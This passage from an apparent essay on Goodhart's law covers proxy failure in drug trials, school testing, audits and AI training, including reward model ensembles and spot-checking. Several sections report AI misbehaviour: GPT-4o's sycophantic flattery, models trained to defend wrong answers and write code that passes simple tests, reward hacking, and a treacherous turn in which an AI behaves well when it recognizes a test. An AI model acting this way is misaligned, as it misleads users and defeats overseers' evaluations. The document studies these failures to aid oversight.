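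It also mattered that the investigators counted deaths. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a randomized trial of another drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The comparison of heart rhythms in the sixth week left out the patients who had died. Among those the researchers could still examine, severe arrhythmias had occurred in 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic agent and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Randomization had shown them that the drug changed the proxy, but survival mattered more to patients.

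Maloney argued that doctors shouldn't judge a drug's effectiveness by how much it reduces extra beats. He noted that beta blockers, another group of heart drugs, had improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing the beats. A doctor who chose treatments by how well they suppressed extra beats could therefore have picked a drug that killed people over one that helped them survive.

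Philosophers disagree about the wider lesson. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* says that people usually take the case to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. Holman, whose argument the paper discusses, sees it as a case of massive bias caused by the drug industry's financial interests, and thinks it can't settle which kind of evidence is better. Maloney mentions vigorous marketing, including advertisements in medical journals that played down the drugs' potential to cause arrhythmias. If Holman is right, the failure was partly adversarial as well as causal. The placebo comparison would still have been needed to find out whether the drugs saved lives.

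A trial's result also may not apply to patients it didn't study. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that CAST justified a warning for patients like those in the trial, but argues that doctors went too far in applying the result to kinds of heart disease that CAST hadn't studied.

Schools and universities can make the same mistake. Manheim notes that high school grades predict success at college, and that taking easier classes raises a student's grades without making the student more successful at college. Adding up more grades or marking more consistently wouldn't expose the error. A school would have to study how students' choice of classes affects their later results, which takes years, and success at college is hard to measure.

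### Better measurement and optimization pressure

A better measure can make harder optimization more attractive, and it doesn't limit how hard anyone optimizes. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds 0.52 to expected G with the original noise and 0.66 with half the noise. This is good if noise is the only problem, because the extra search finds better options.

It is bad news if the proxy stops tracking the goal at the extremes. Suppose the proxy measures a quantity that is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of one, and that options become harmful when this quantity is above 3. Only about one option in 740 is harmful. Someone picks the option with the highest reading out of 1,000:

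| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of picking a harmful option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0 | 74% |

The noise had been protecting the designer by making the search less effective. Removing it would help only if the designer also found out what happens above 3 and kept the search below that point. Similarly, a reward model's improved accuracy on ordinary answers isn't a reason to weaken the KL penalty, because the improvement may not extend to the unusual answers that a weaker penalty would allow.

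## Using several measures together

Designers can combine several measures into one target, or leave one measure out of the target and use it only to check whether the goal is improving. Combining measures reduces errors that differ between them. A measure outside the target can expose an error that all the measures in the target have, as counting deaths did in CAST, but only if it doesn't have the same error.

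### How many judges a panel is worth

In AI training, the measures are often judges, meaning reward models or language models that score answers. Suppose J judges score the same answer, each judge's error has a variance of one, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, which isn't negative. We can split each error into a part that all the judges share, with variance r, and a private part, with variance 1 − r. Averaging leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the private part by J, so the variance of the average error is

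r + (1 − r)/J.

With independent judges it would be 1/J. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

1/(r + (1 − r)/J) = J/(1 + (J − 1)r).

With r = 0.6, five judges count as about 1.5 independent judges, and fifty count as about 1.6. No panel can count as more than 1/r, or about 1.67. The table applies this to the earlier example of picking the best of 100 candidates, where G and each judge's error have a standard deviation of one.

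| Judges | Effective number, r = 0.6 | Expected G, r = 0.6 | Expected G, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2.48 |

Two judges with independent errors would do better than the fifty correlated ones, with an expected G of 2.05.

Real panels seem to be closer to the correlated case. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a study by Kohli (2026) of nine leading language models from seven families. Together, the nine models provided only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula.

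### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores developers combine. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and measured quality with a gold reward model. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the preferences, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

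Scores from several judges can be combined by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five judges give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10, and all give a second answer 3. The first answer ranks higher by average, 3.6 to 3, although only one judge rates it highly. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 3 to 2, and by the average minus half the variance, 3 to about -1.5.

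In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, plain averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, preventing it required a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance.

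Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but pairs with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

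On a summarization task, best-of-n with a single reward model had an average win rate of 85.3% against the language model's ordinary summaries. Averaging five reward models with the same pretraining raised it to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. In every ensemble that Coste and colleagues tested, the reward models shared their pretraining, as they do in many ensembles designed to use less computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that save computing power by sharing most of their parameters, which probably also makes their errors more alike.

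Different pretraining didn't prevent every failure. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against the more varied ensemble, about 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and included longer stretches copied from the original text. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so combining their scores more cautiously would hardly have helped.

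The researchers think this happens because reward models can disagree about borderline answers yet extrapolate in the same wrong way to answers far from their training data. If so, disagreement within an ensemble is least useful as a warning on those distant answers, where optimization is most likely to cause problems.

### Errors that all the judges share

Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't find a shared error from the judges' scores without further assumptions. If every judge gives answer A a 7 and answer B a 5, A could be two points better, or the answers could be equally good and every judge could be overrating A by two points because it is a list. The scores are the same in both cases. More generally, adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

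Disagreement among the judges reflects only the errors they don't share. If five judges' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, the variance among their scores for an answer averages 0.64, and the variance of their average error is 0.36. If the correlation is 0.9, these figures are 0.08 and 0.92, so the judges agree much more closely but their average is much less accurate. A developer who trusts answers the judges agree on could therefore be keeping the worst mistakes.

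The developer needs an outside anchor, such as human review or an exact check of the answer. If the anchor is noisy, the noise looks just like an error the judges share, because each of the anchor's mistakes affects the comparison with every judge in the same way. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can correct for this if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, but this may be hard to arrange. They tried two reward models from different families as anchors, and the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on school mathematics and -0.21 on open-ended prompts.

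They also derive an upper limit on how much the winning score in best-of-n overstates quality, assuming the errors have light tails. The limit grows with the square root of the product of the error variance and log n. Halving the variance of the average error therefore offsets squaring the number of candidates, for example from 100 to 10,000. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, however, adding judges cannot reduce that variance to half of a single judge's.

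In one audit, a panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 judges. With 32 candidate answers from one language model, using the panel instead of a single judge reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 on a standardized scale. The panel improved the choice of answer less, reducing the shortfall from the best available answer from 1.80 to 1.62.

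These figures depend on the separate reward model used as the anchor. Independent noise in the anchor would make the panel's errors look more correlated than they are, while errors the anchor shared with the panel would make them look less correlated.

Another audit used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be right or wrong. For each problem, a panel of five judges picked one of 32 candidate answers. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate, but the panel picked a correct answer for only 10% of all problems. Five judges did better than one by 2.8 percentage points on average, and no other way of combining their scores clearly beat plain averaging. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

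### Keeping a measure out of the target

Eisenstein and colleagues tried two held-out evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that wasn't trained on those data. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as training moved the model further from the reference policy. Developers who relied only on the larger reward model would have overestimated the answers' quality.

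In schools, a test that carries no rewards or penalties can serve as the held-out measure. In the 1990s, Kentucky attached high stakes to its state test, KIRIS. Teachers could earn money for better results (Education Week, 1998), and the state could take over schools whose scores fell or consistently failed to rise (FairTest, *Kentucky's Assessment Program*). White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every subject area, the largest in reading and mathematics.

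RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the improvement was real learning rather than score inflation. They compared gains on KIRIS with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carried no rewards or penalties for Kentucky's schools. Better reading should raise scores on both tests, whereas coaching for KIRIS should mostly raise KIRIS scores. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* later cited the Kentucky study as evidence that high-stakes tests can distort scores.

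*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

However, some of Kentucky's progress did appear on the federal test. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that fourth-grade reading scores had risen significantly since 1994. Critics could have attributed the rise to NAEP's exclusion of some students. A researcher looked at how similar students had done on the state's own reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The high-stakes state test thus helped to examine a possible flaw in the held-out federal one.

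A gap between two tests doesn't prove inflation either. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that scores should rise faster on a test that matches the state's curriculum. Suppose a state test covers ten topics, and a national test gives equal weight to those ten and ten others. If students learn the state's topics well enough to answer an additional 20% of the questions on them, the state score rises by 20 percentage points and the national score by 10, without any gaming. Researchers can separate the two explanations by checking the national test's questions on the shared topics, where real learning should also raise scores by about 20 points.

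Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a study of 26 states in which state test trends exceeded NAEP trends by an average of 0.08 standard deviations between 2003 and 2005. They list differences in content, teaching to the test and other threats to validity as possible reasons. An average gap that small doesn't suggest that most gains everywhere were fake, though the gap could differ greatly between states.

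The held-out comparison also has to continue after people attach stakes to the proxy. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) explains that evidence of a test's validity gathered under low-stakes conditions can't justify using the test for accountability. The 25 reward models had a similar problem, since their accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict how differently they would behave under optimization.

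### How effort moves to what is measured

Combining measures into a target also affects how people divide their time. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education add nothing to it. He suggests including even crude measures of the missing subjects, such as hours spent in arts classes, because they at least reduce the pressure to cancel those classes.

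Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, suggest weakening the incentive instead. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends mainly on the total effort. Paying more for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work and the worker responds strongly to incentive pay.

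Suppose a teacher will prepare lessons for 10 hours a week on a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is split between basic skills and curiosity. The benefit to students is the square root of the hours spent on basic skills plus the square root of the hours spent on curiosity. An even split gives a benefit of 4.47. If the school introduces a bonus for basic skills, however small, the teacher gains by spending all 10 hours on them, and the benefit drops to 3.16. A bonus that made the teacher spend 20 hours on basic skills would only bring the benefit back to 4.47.

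This argument assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of unrewarded work. If the teacher would do nothing without a bonus, even a narrow bonus is an improvement. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for more open-ended work, though this doesn't help if the same lesson has to teach both.

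*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this model to AI agents. An answer has several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent has a limited budget of effort and behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

- λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × designer's weight, if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ) × designer's weight, if it doesn't

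Here λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The paper proves that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

We can apply this to the teacher's two tasks by giving each a weight of one in the designer's aims and giving basic skills a weight of one in the reward. With λ = 0.5, basic skills get 80% of the effort and the total benefit is 5% below its maximum. With λ = 0.9, they get 99% of the effort and the benefit is 23% below its maximum. So the more an agent shares the designer's aims, the less complete the set of measures needs to be.

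The paper also defines a distortion index, the agent's weight for a quality divided by the designer's. Developers could estimate it before deployment to find out where hacking is likely. But the paper goes too far in claiming that a measured quality with an index above 1 always gets too much effort. If three equally important qualities have indices of 5, 1.1 and 0.5, with the same square-root returns as before, the quality with an index of 1.1 gets less than 5% of the effort instead of a third. Developers therefore need to compare the indices with one another.

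Its second main result is that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools. If each tool adds one quality to check and each pair of tools adds another, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A team that writes five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10% with 100 tools.

A single judgement of the final result might also cover all of these interactions. The paper argues that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but in its model, a single score that weighted every quality as the designer does would cause no distortion. The difficulty is building such a score, and the paper has no experiments showing how close developers can get.

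### Choosing measures for the mechanism

For regressional failure, a new judge's independence can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose the current judge's scores have an error variance of 1. Averaging them with the scores of an equally accurate judge, whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with the first judge's, lowers the variance to 0.95. Averaging them instead with the scores of an independent judge that has twice the error variance lowers it to 0.75. If the errors are occasionally enormous, the median is safer than the average, as with the faulty scoring system.

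Extremal failure is harder to catch because judges trained on similar examples may all misjudge an unfamiliar answer. Taking the lowest score helps if at least one judge gives the bad answer a low score. But when the judges' errors are independent, this rule can reject a good answer because a single judge scored it too low. Eisenstein and colleagues generally found it inferior to the other rules they tried.

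A panel of measures is useless against causal failure if the same intervention can improve all of them without advancing the goal. Ten heart monitors would all have made the drugs in CAST look effective. A low-stakes test can have this weakness too, because drilling general test-taking skills may also raise its scores. The held-out measure should therefore be as close to the goal as possible, rather than just another test of the same kind.

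When people try to game the measures, how designers combine them matters as much as how many they use. In an average of seven criteria, raising one by seven points has the same effect as raising all seven by one, so people can concentrate on whichever is easiest to game. If each criterion has a minimum standard, they have to game every one they can't meet honestly, but an honest person can also fail because of one unlucky score.

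People have little reason to game a measure that has no stakes, and keeping measures secret or choosing them at random can protect those that do. These protections are weaker against a treacherous turn, because an AI system planning one has a reason to do well on anything it recognizes as a test, whether or not the score counts towards its reward.

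## Checking samples by hand

All the measures in a set can miss the same fault, but a person who reads some of the outputs may still notice it. Spot-checking therefore seems to need less theory than the other generic remedies. How well it works depends on how many outputs people check, how they choose them, and how many of the bad ones they recognize.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose a share p of all outputs is bad and reviewers recognize a share s of the bad ones. The chance that n random checks catch at least one is

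1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ.

If 1% of outputs are bad and reviewers recognize all of them, reviewers who check 300 outputs have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If they recognize only 30% of bad outputs, that chance falls to about 59%, and they need to check about 1,000 outputs to bring it back to 95%.

The value of s also affects what reviewers can conclude when they find no bad outputs. If they recognize every bad output and find none in a sample of 300, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of outputs are bad. If they recognize only 30% of bad outputs, the same result only lets them rule out rates above roughly 3.3%.

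A second reviewer helps more by reading new outputs than by rereading the first reviewer's. If two people read the same 300 outputs and miss problems independently, the chance of catching at least one problem rises from 59% with one reviewer to 78% with two. Giving the second person 300 new outputs raises it to 84%. If both reviewers miss the same kinds of problem, rereading adds nothing, but reading new outputs still raises the chance to 84%.

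Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 2% of good outputs and recognize 30% of bad ones, 300 checks produce about six false alarms and about one correct flag, and someone has to investigate all seven to find the correct one.

Checking samples by hand is useful mainly if it leads somebody to stop or repair the system, because the checks themselves catch few of the bad outputs. If a service gives a million answers a day and 1% are bad, 300 perfect checks find about three of the 10,000 bad answers. Checks are also nearly useless against very rare disasters. It takes about three million perfect checks to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a million outputs.

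### Choosing what to check

Random checks are inefficient if reviewers know where bad outputs are likely to be. Suppose again that 1% of outputs are bad, but all of them are among the 5% with the highest proxy scores, as might happen with extremal Goodhart. One in five of those high-scoring outputs is then bad, so 14 perfect checks among them are about as likely to find a bad output as 300 random ones. If reviewers recognize only 30% of the bad outputs they check, they need 49 checks instead of about 1,000. Reviewers can also use automated detectors of reward hacking to choose which outputs to check. But reviewers who check only the top scores will miss any bad outputs elsewhere.

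For regressional Goodhart, people can use the proxy to pick finalists and careful checks to choose among them. In the earlier example with normal noise, the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 100 had an expected G of 1.77. If someone instead measures G exactly for the ten highest scorers and picks the best, expected G rises to about 2.4. Measuring all 100 exactly would raise it only to 2.51.

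Causal failure is the hardest to see when checking samples by hand, because each case can look normal. For example, reading patients' files one by one wouldn't have shown that the drugs in CAST were harmful.

### When the threat of a check is enough

If someone is gaming the proxy on purpose, checks can work without catching anyone. A person who cares only about the money has no reason to cheat if

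chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose an employee can gain £100 by faking a report. An auditor checks 5% of reports and recognizes 30% of the fakes among them, so the chance of being caught is 1.5%. To make faking unprofitable on average, the penalty, including the loss of the £100, has to exceed about £6,700.

This condition matters only for adversarial Goodhart. The prospect of a check doesn't reduce random noise or make a drug safer, so in these cases a check is useful only for the problems it finds.

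The chance of being caught is also lower than the chance of being checked, since the checker may miss the problem, lack proof or take a bribe. Manheim adds that law enforcement is less effective when it is arbitrary or when people can often avoid punishment.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the threat of audits in 608 Javanese villages that were about to build roads with government money. Normally, a project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely audit the project and read out their findings at a public meeting.

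To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and wages, which the team used to estimate what each road had cost to build. The missing money was the difference between what the village claimed to have spent and this estimate. Some material is always lost during construction, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

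The share of spending on the main items that was missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Other analyses of the data put the reduction at 5 to 9 percentage points. Olken found no difference between villages that auditors visited during construction and those they visited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded.

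Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. Village officials therefore had less to fear from prosecutors than from voters. Olken's estimates suggest that audits cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. Audits were equally certain in the other villages, so the heavier penalty probably explains the larger effect.

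The audits may also have shifted some of the corruption into hiring. Project officials gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, and the auditors didn't examine who had been hired. Olken notes that the reason could be innocent, since relatives may be more reliable workers.

An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment didn't test this.

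He also tried having villagers do the checking, by inviting hundreds of them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In some villages, villagers also received anonymous comment forms. On average, neither measure reduced missing spending by much. The invitations reduced theft of wages, which workers had a personal reason to prevent, but not theft of materials. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because neighbourhood heads who handed them out seem to have given them to supporters of the project.

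*Monitoring Corruption*, a 2020 draft by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, reanalyses the experiment and finds that villagers' participation had a large effect where there was no audit and no effect where there was an audit. If this is right, people who add a second kind of check can't work out the total benefit by adding up what each check achieves on its own.

### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

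People who check samples may have reasons to report good news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires certain polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably making up numbers.

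Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

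Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, such false reports fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better people. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these factories, so they had the most to lose from an honest report.

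The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the 20% re-checks, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some risk of a re-check. The accuracy formula was also a flawed proxy, because it averaged differences across pollutants. An auditor could in principle offset a reading that was too low with another that was too high.

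### Suspicion against random choice

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about pollution.

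In Chicago's public schools, scores on a standardized test helped decide which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. They looked for unusual rises in scores and for suspicious answers, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

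In 2002, the head of the school system invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports on 117 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating in 76 of them. Another 17 had large gains but no suspicious answers, and the other 24 were chosen at random from the remaining classrooms. Trained staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the first and guarded the answer sheets.

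The table shows the average change in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

| Classrooms | Reading, gain over the year | Reading, change on retest | Mathematics, gain over the year | Mathematics, change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | -16.2 | 30.0 | -10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 16.6 | -8.8 | 17.3 | -10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 26.2 | -6.8 | not tested | not tested |
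| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | -3.3 |
| Random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | -2.3 | 14.5 | -2.3 |

In mathematics, the most suspicious classrooms had improved by almost the same amount as those whose large gains appeared honest, but the two groups could be told apart by their answer patterns. The school system had recently been choosing classrooms for retests by the size of their gains, which would not have separated the two groups.

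Scores in 29 classrooms dropped so much, by more than a year's progress on average, that officials investigated them further. If 4–5% of classrooms cheat, a random choice of 117 would have included only five or six cheating classrooms. The comparison with the random group is slightly unfair, because Jacob and Levitt removed the classrooms they suspected before drawing it. But a fully random set of 24 would have contained only about one cheating classroom.

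Pupils might have tried less hard on a retest that didn't count, but scores in the randomly chosen classrooms fell only slightly, so this couldn't explain the large drops elsewhere. Retesting also improved the method. Jacob and Levitt had weighted their four signs of suspicious answers equally, but getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a drop much better than identical blocks of answers did.

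However, diagnosis finds only the kinds of cheating it is designed to detect. The method wouldn't have selected any of the four classrooms that officials heard about through anonymous tips, yet their reading scores also fell noticeably. Some random checks are therefore worth keeping to find kinds of cheating nobody has thought of.

Before the retests, teachers were almost never punished for cheating. Jacob and Levitt knew of one disciplinary case in a decade, although they estimated that about 200 classrooms cheated each year. If those figures held throughout and each classroom had one culprit, the chance of punishment was about 1 in 2,000. A teacher for whom cheating was worth one month's pay would have been deterred only by a penalty worth more than 160 years' pay. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon later reported that six teachers had been fired and three principals reprimanded. If six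 in 200 culprits are fired, the chance is 3%, and a penalty worth about three years' pay would be enough to deter the same teacher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies also have people try out a model before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which testers noticed a problem and the company released the model anyway.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

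Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

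The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because, like the new reward signal, it depended on what users liked in the moment, and users often like being agreed with. The testers applied a different standard, so even their vague doubts gave OpenAI information that the larger test couldn't.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would:

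- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- give spot-checks more weight in the final decision
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its release

The sycophancy evaluations address a fault that OpenAI has diagnosed, while giving spot-checks more weight is a generic fix that could help with faults it hasn't yet identified. A company that held back every update its testers felt uneasy about might delay many good ones. It's hard to judge how many, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

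### Errors that get past reviewers

Training on human approval can also make a model's errors harder for reviewers to see. In experiments published in 2024, researchers trained language models on difficult reading questions and programming tasks, then had reviewers judge the answers within a few minutes. Reviewers approved more answers after the training, but the answers were not generally more correct. Reviewers accepted more of the wrong ones because the models had become better at defending wrong answers and at writing faulty code that passed simple tests.

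Critics have since questioned whether the training resembled normal practice closely enough, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Other researchers have tried to help reviewers by having a second model critique the answers. These critiques have helped people find more bugs in code, but they also include bugs that don't exist.

If training does lower s, spot-check results can improve while the model gets worse. Suppose that before training, 1% of outputs are bad and reviewers recognize 30% of them. They flag three bad outputs in every 1,000 they check. After training, 2% are bad but reviewers recognize only 10% of them, so they flag two in every 1,000. A developer who watches only this number would conclude that bad outputs had fallen by a third, when they had doubled.

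Developers can make this more likely by training on the reviewers' verdicts. Penalizing the errors that reviewers catch discourages the kinds they recognize but not the kinds they miss, which may then make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training, just as they hold out some tests.

Developers can also measure s directly by adding outputs with known errors to the sample. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, s is about 30%, and developers can use that figure to correct the estimated rate of bad outputs. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the model's own. Errors written by people may be easier to spot than errors that survived training on human approval, which would lead developers to overestimate s.

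## Finding out which failure is at work

Someone who notices a bad output may still not know what caused it. Suppose a company trains a coding agent to pass automatic tests. During training, the average share of tests its solutions pass rises from 60% to 80%, but the share of solutions users accept falls from 50% to 40%. The pass rate is the proxy (M), and user acceptance is the best available measure of the goal (G). M and G should move together differently under each of the four mechanisms, so the company can test for each one.

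The company should first check that quality really fell. Users may have started giving the agent harder tasks, or become harder to please. To rule this out, it can have both versions attempt the same tasks and ask users to judge the solutions without telling them which version wrote each one. Suppose the figures are still 50% and 40%.

The measure of the goal can also hide a failure, as it did in *Better Call Reward*. The legal model's true reward counted a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as -1 and a missing answer as 0. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The true reward stayed roughly flat because guessing and not answering both average about zero.

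### Testing for regressional failure

If noise is the only problem, the gap between M and G grows steadily as M rises, and shrinkage predicts its size. Testing this requires a random sample of the old version's solutions, with the pass rate and the users' verdict for each. Suppose in this sample, each extra percentage point of pass rate goes with half a point more acceptance, and a pass rate of 80% should therefore come with an acceptance rate of about 60%. The new version's acceptance rate is 20 points below that, so noise doesn't explain its failure.

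A quicker check is whether expected G has fallen below its starting average. Selecting for high scores can't cause this if errors are independent of quality, because a better solution is then always at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. The faulty scoring system in the earlier example brought expected G back to its average, but no lower. The drop in acceptance from 50% to 40% is therefore enough to show that independent noise isn't the only cause. If acceptance had risen to 60% and then fallen to 52%, noise alone could still explain it.

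The size of the gap alone is not informative. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy is always wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so best-of-n can't do any harm.

The test can mislead if the company saves money by using a second set of automatic tests instead of users. The two sets probably share some errors, which would make the pass rate look like a better guide to quality than it is.

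### Testing for extremal failure

Here the company looks for a proxy value beyond which G suddenly drops. It sorts solutions into bands by pass rate and has users judge the same number from each band. The old version rarely scores in the top band, but automatic tests take few resources, so the company can generate thousands of solutions and send users only the ones it needs. With 100 solutions per band, each acceptance rate is accurate to within about 10 points, enough to detect a large drop but not a small one.

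Suppose users accept these shares:

| Pass rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 45% | 40% |
| 60–80% | 55% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 65% | 40% |

The old version's acceptance rate keeps rising up to the top band, so there is no sign of a break. In an extremal failure, acceptance for both versions would have looked normal in the lower bands and dropped in the top one.

A drop at the top isn't conclusive either, because occasional huge scoring errors produce the same pattern. The company can tell whether errors or unusual solutions caused the drop by scoring the top solutions again. A random error will probably disappear the second time, while an unusual solution will keep its high score.

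If no drop appears, that shows only that there is no break among the solutions examined. This is a practical form of Maier and colleagues' argument that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The problem is worse when the proxy has a maximum. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, for example, so harder optimization may produce increasingly strange solutions with the same perfect score.

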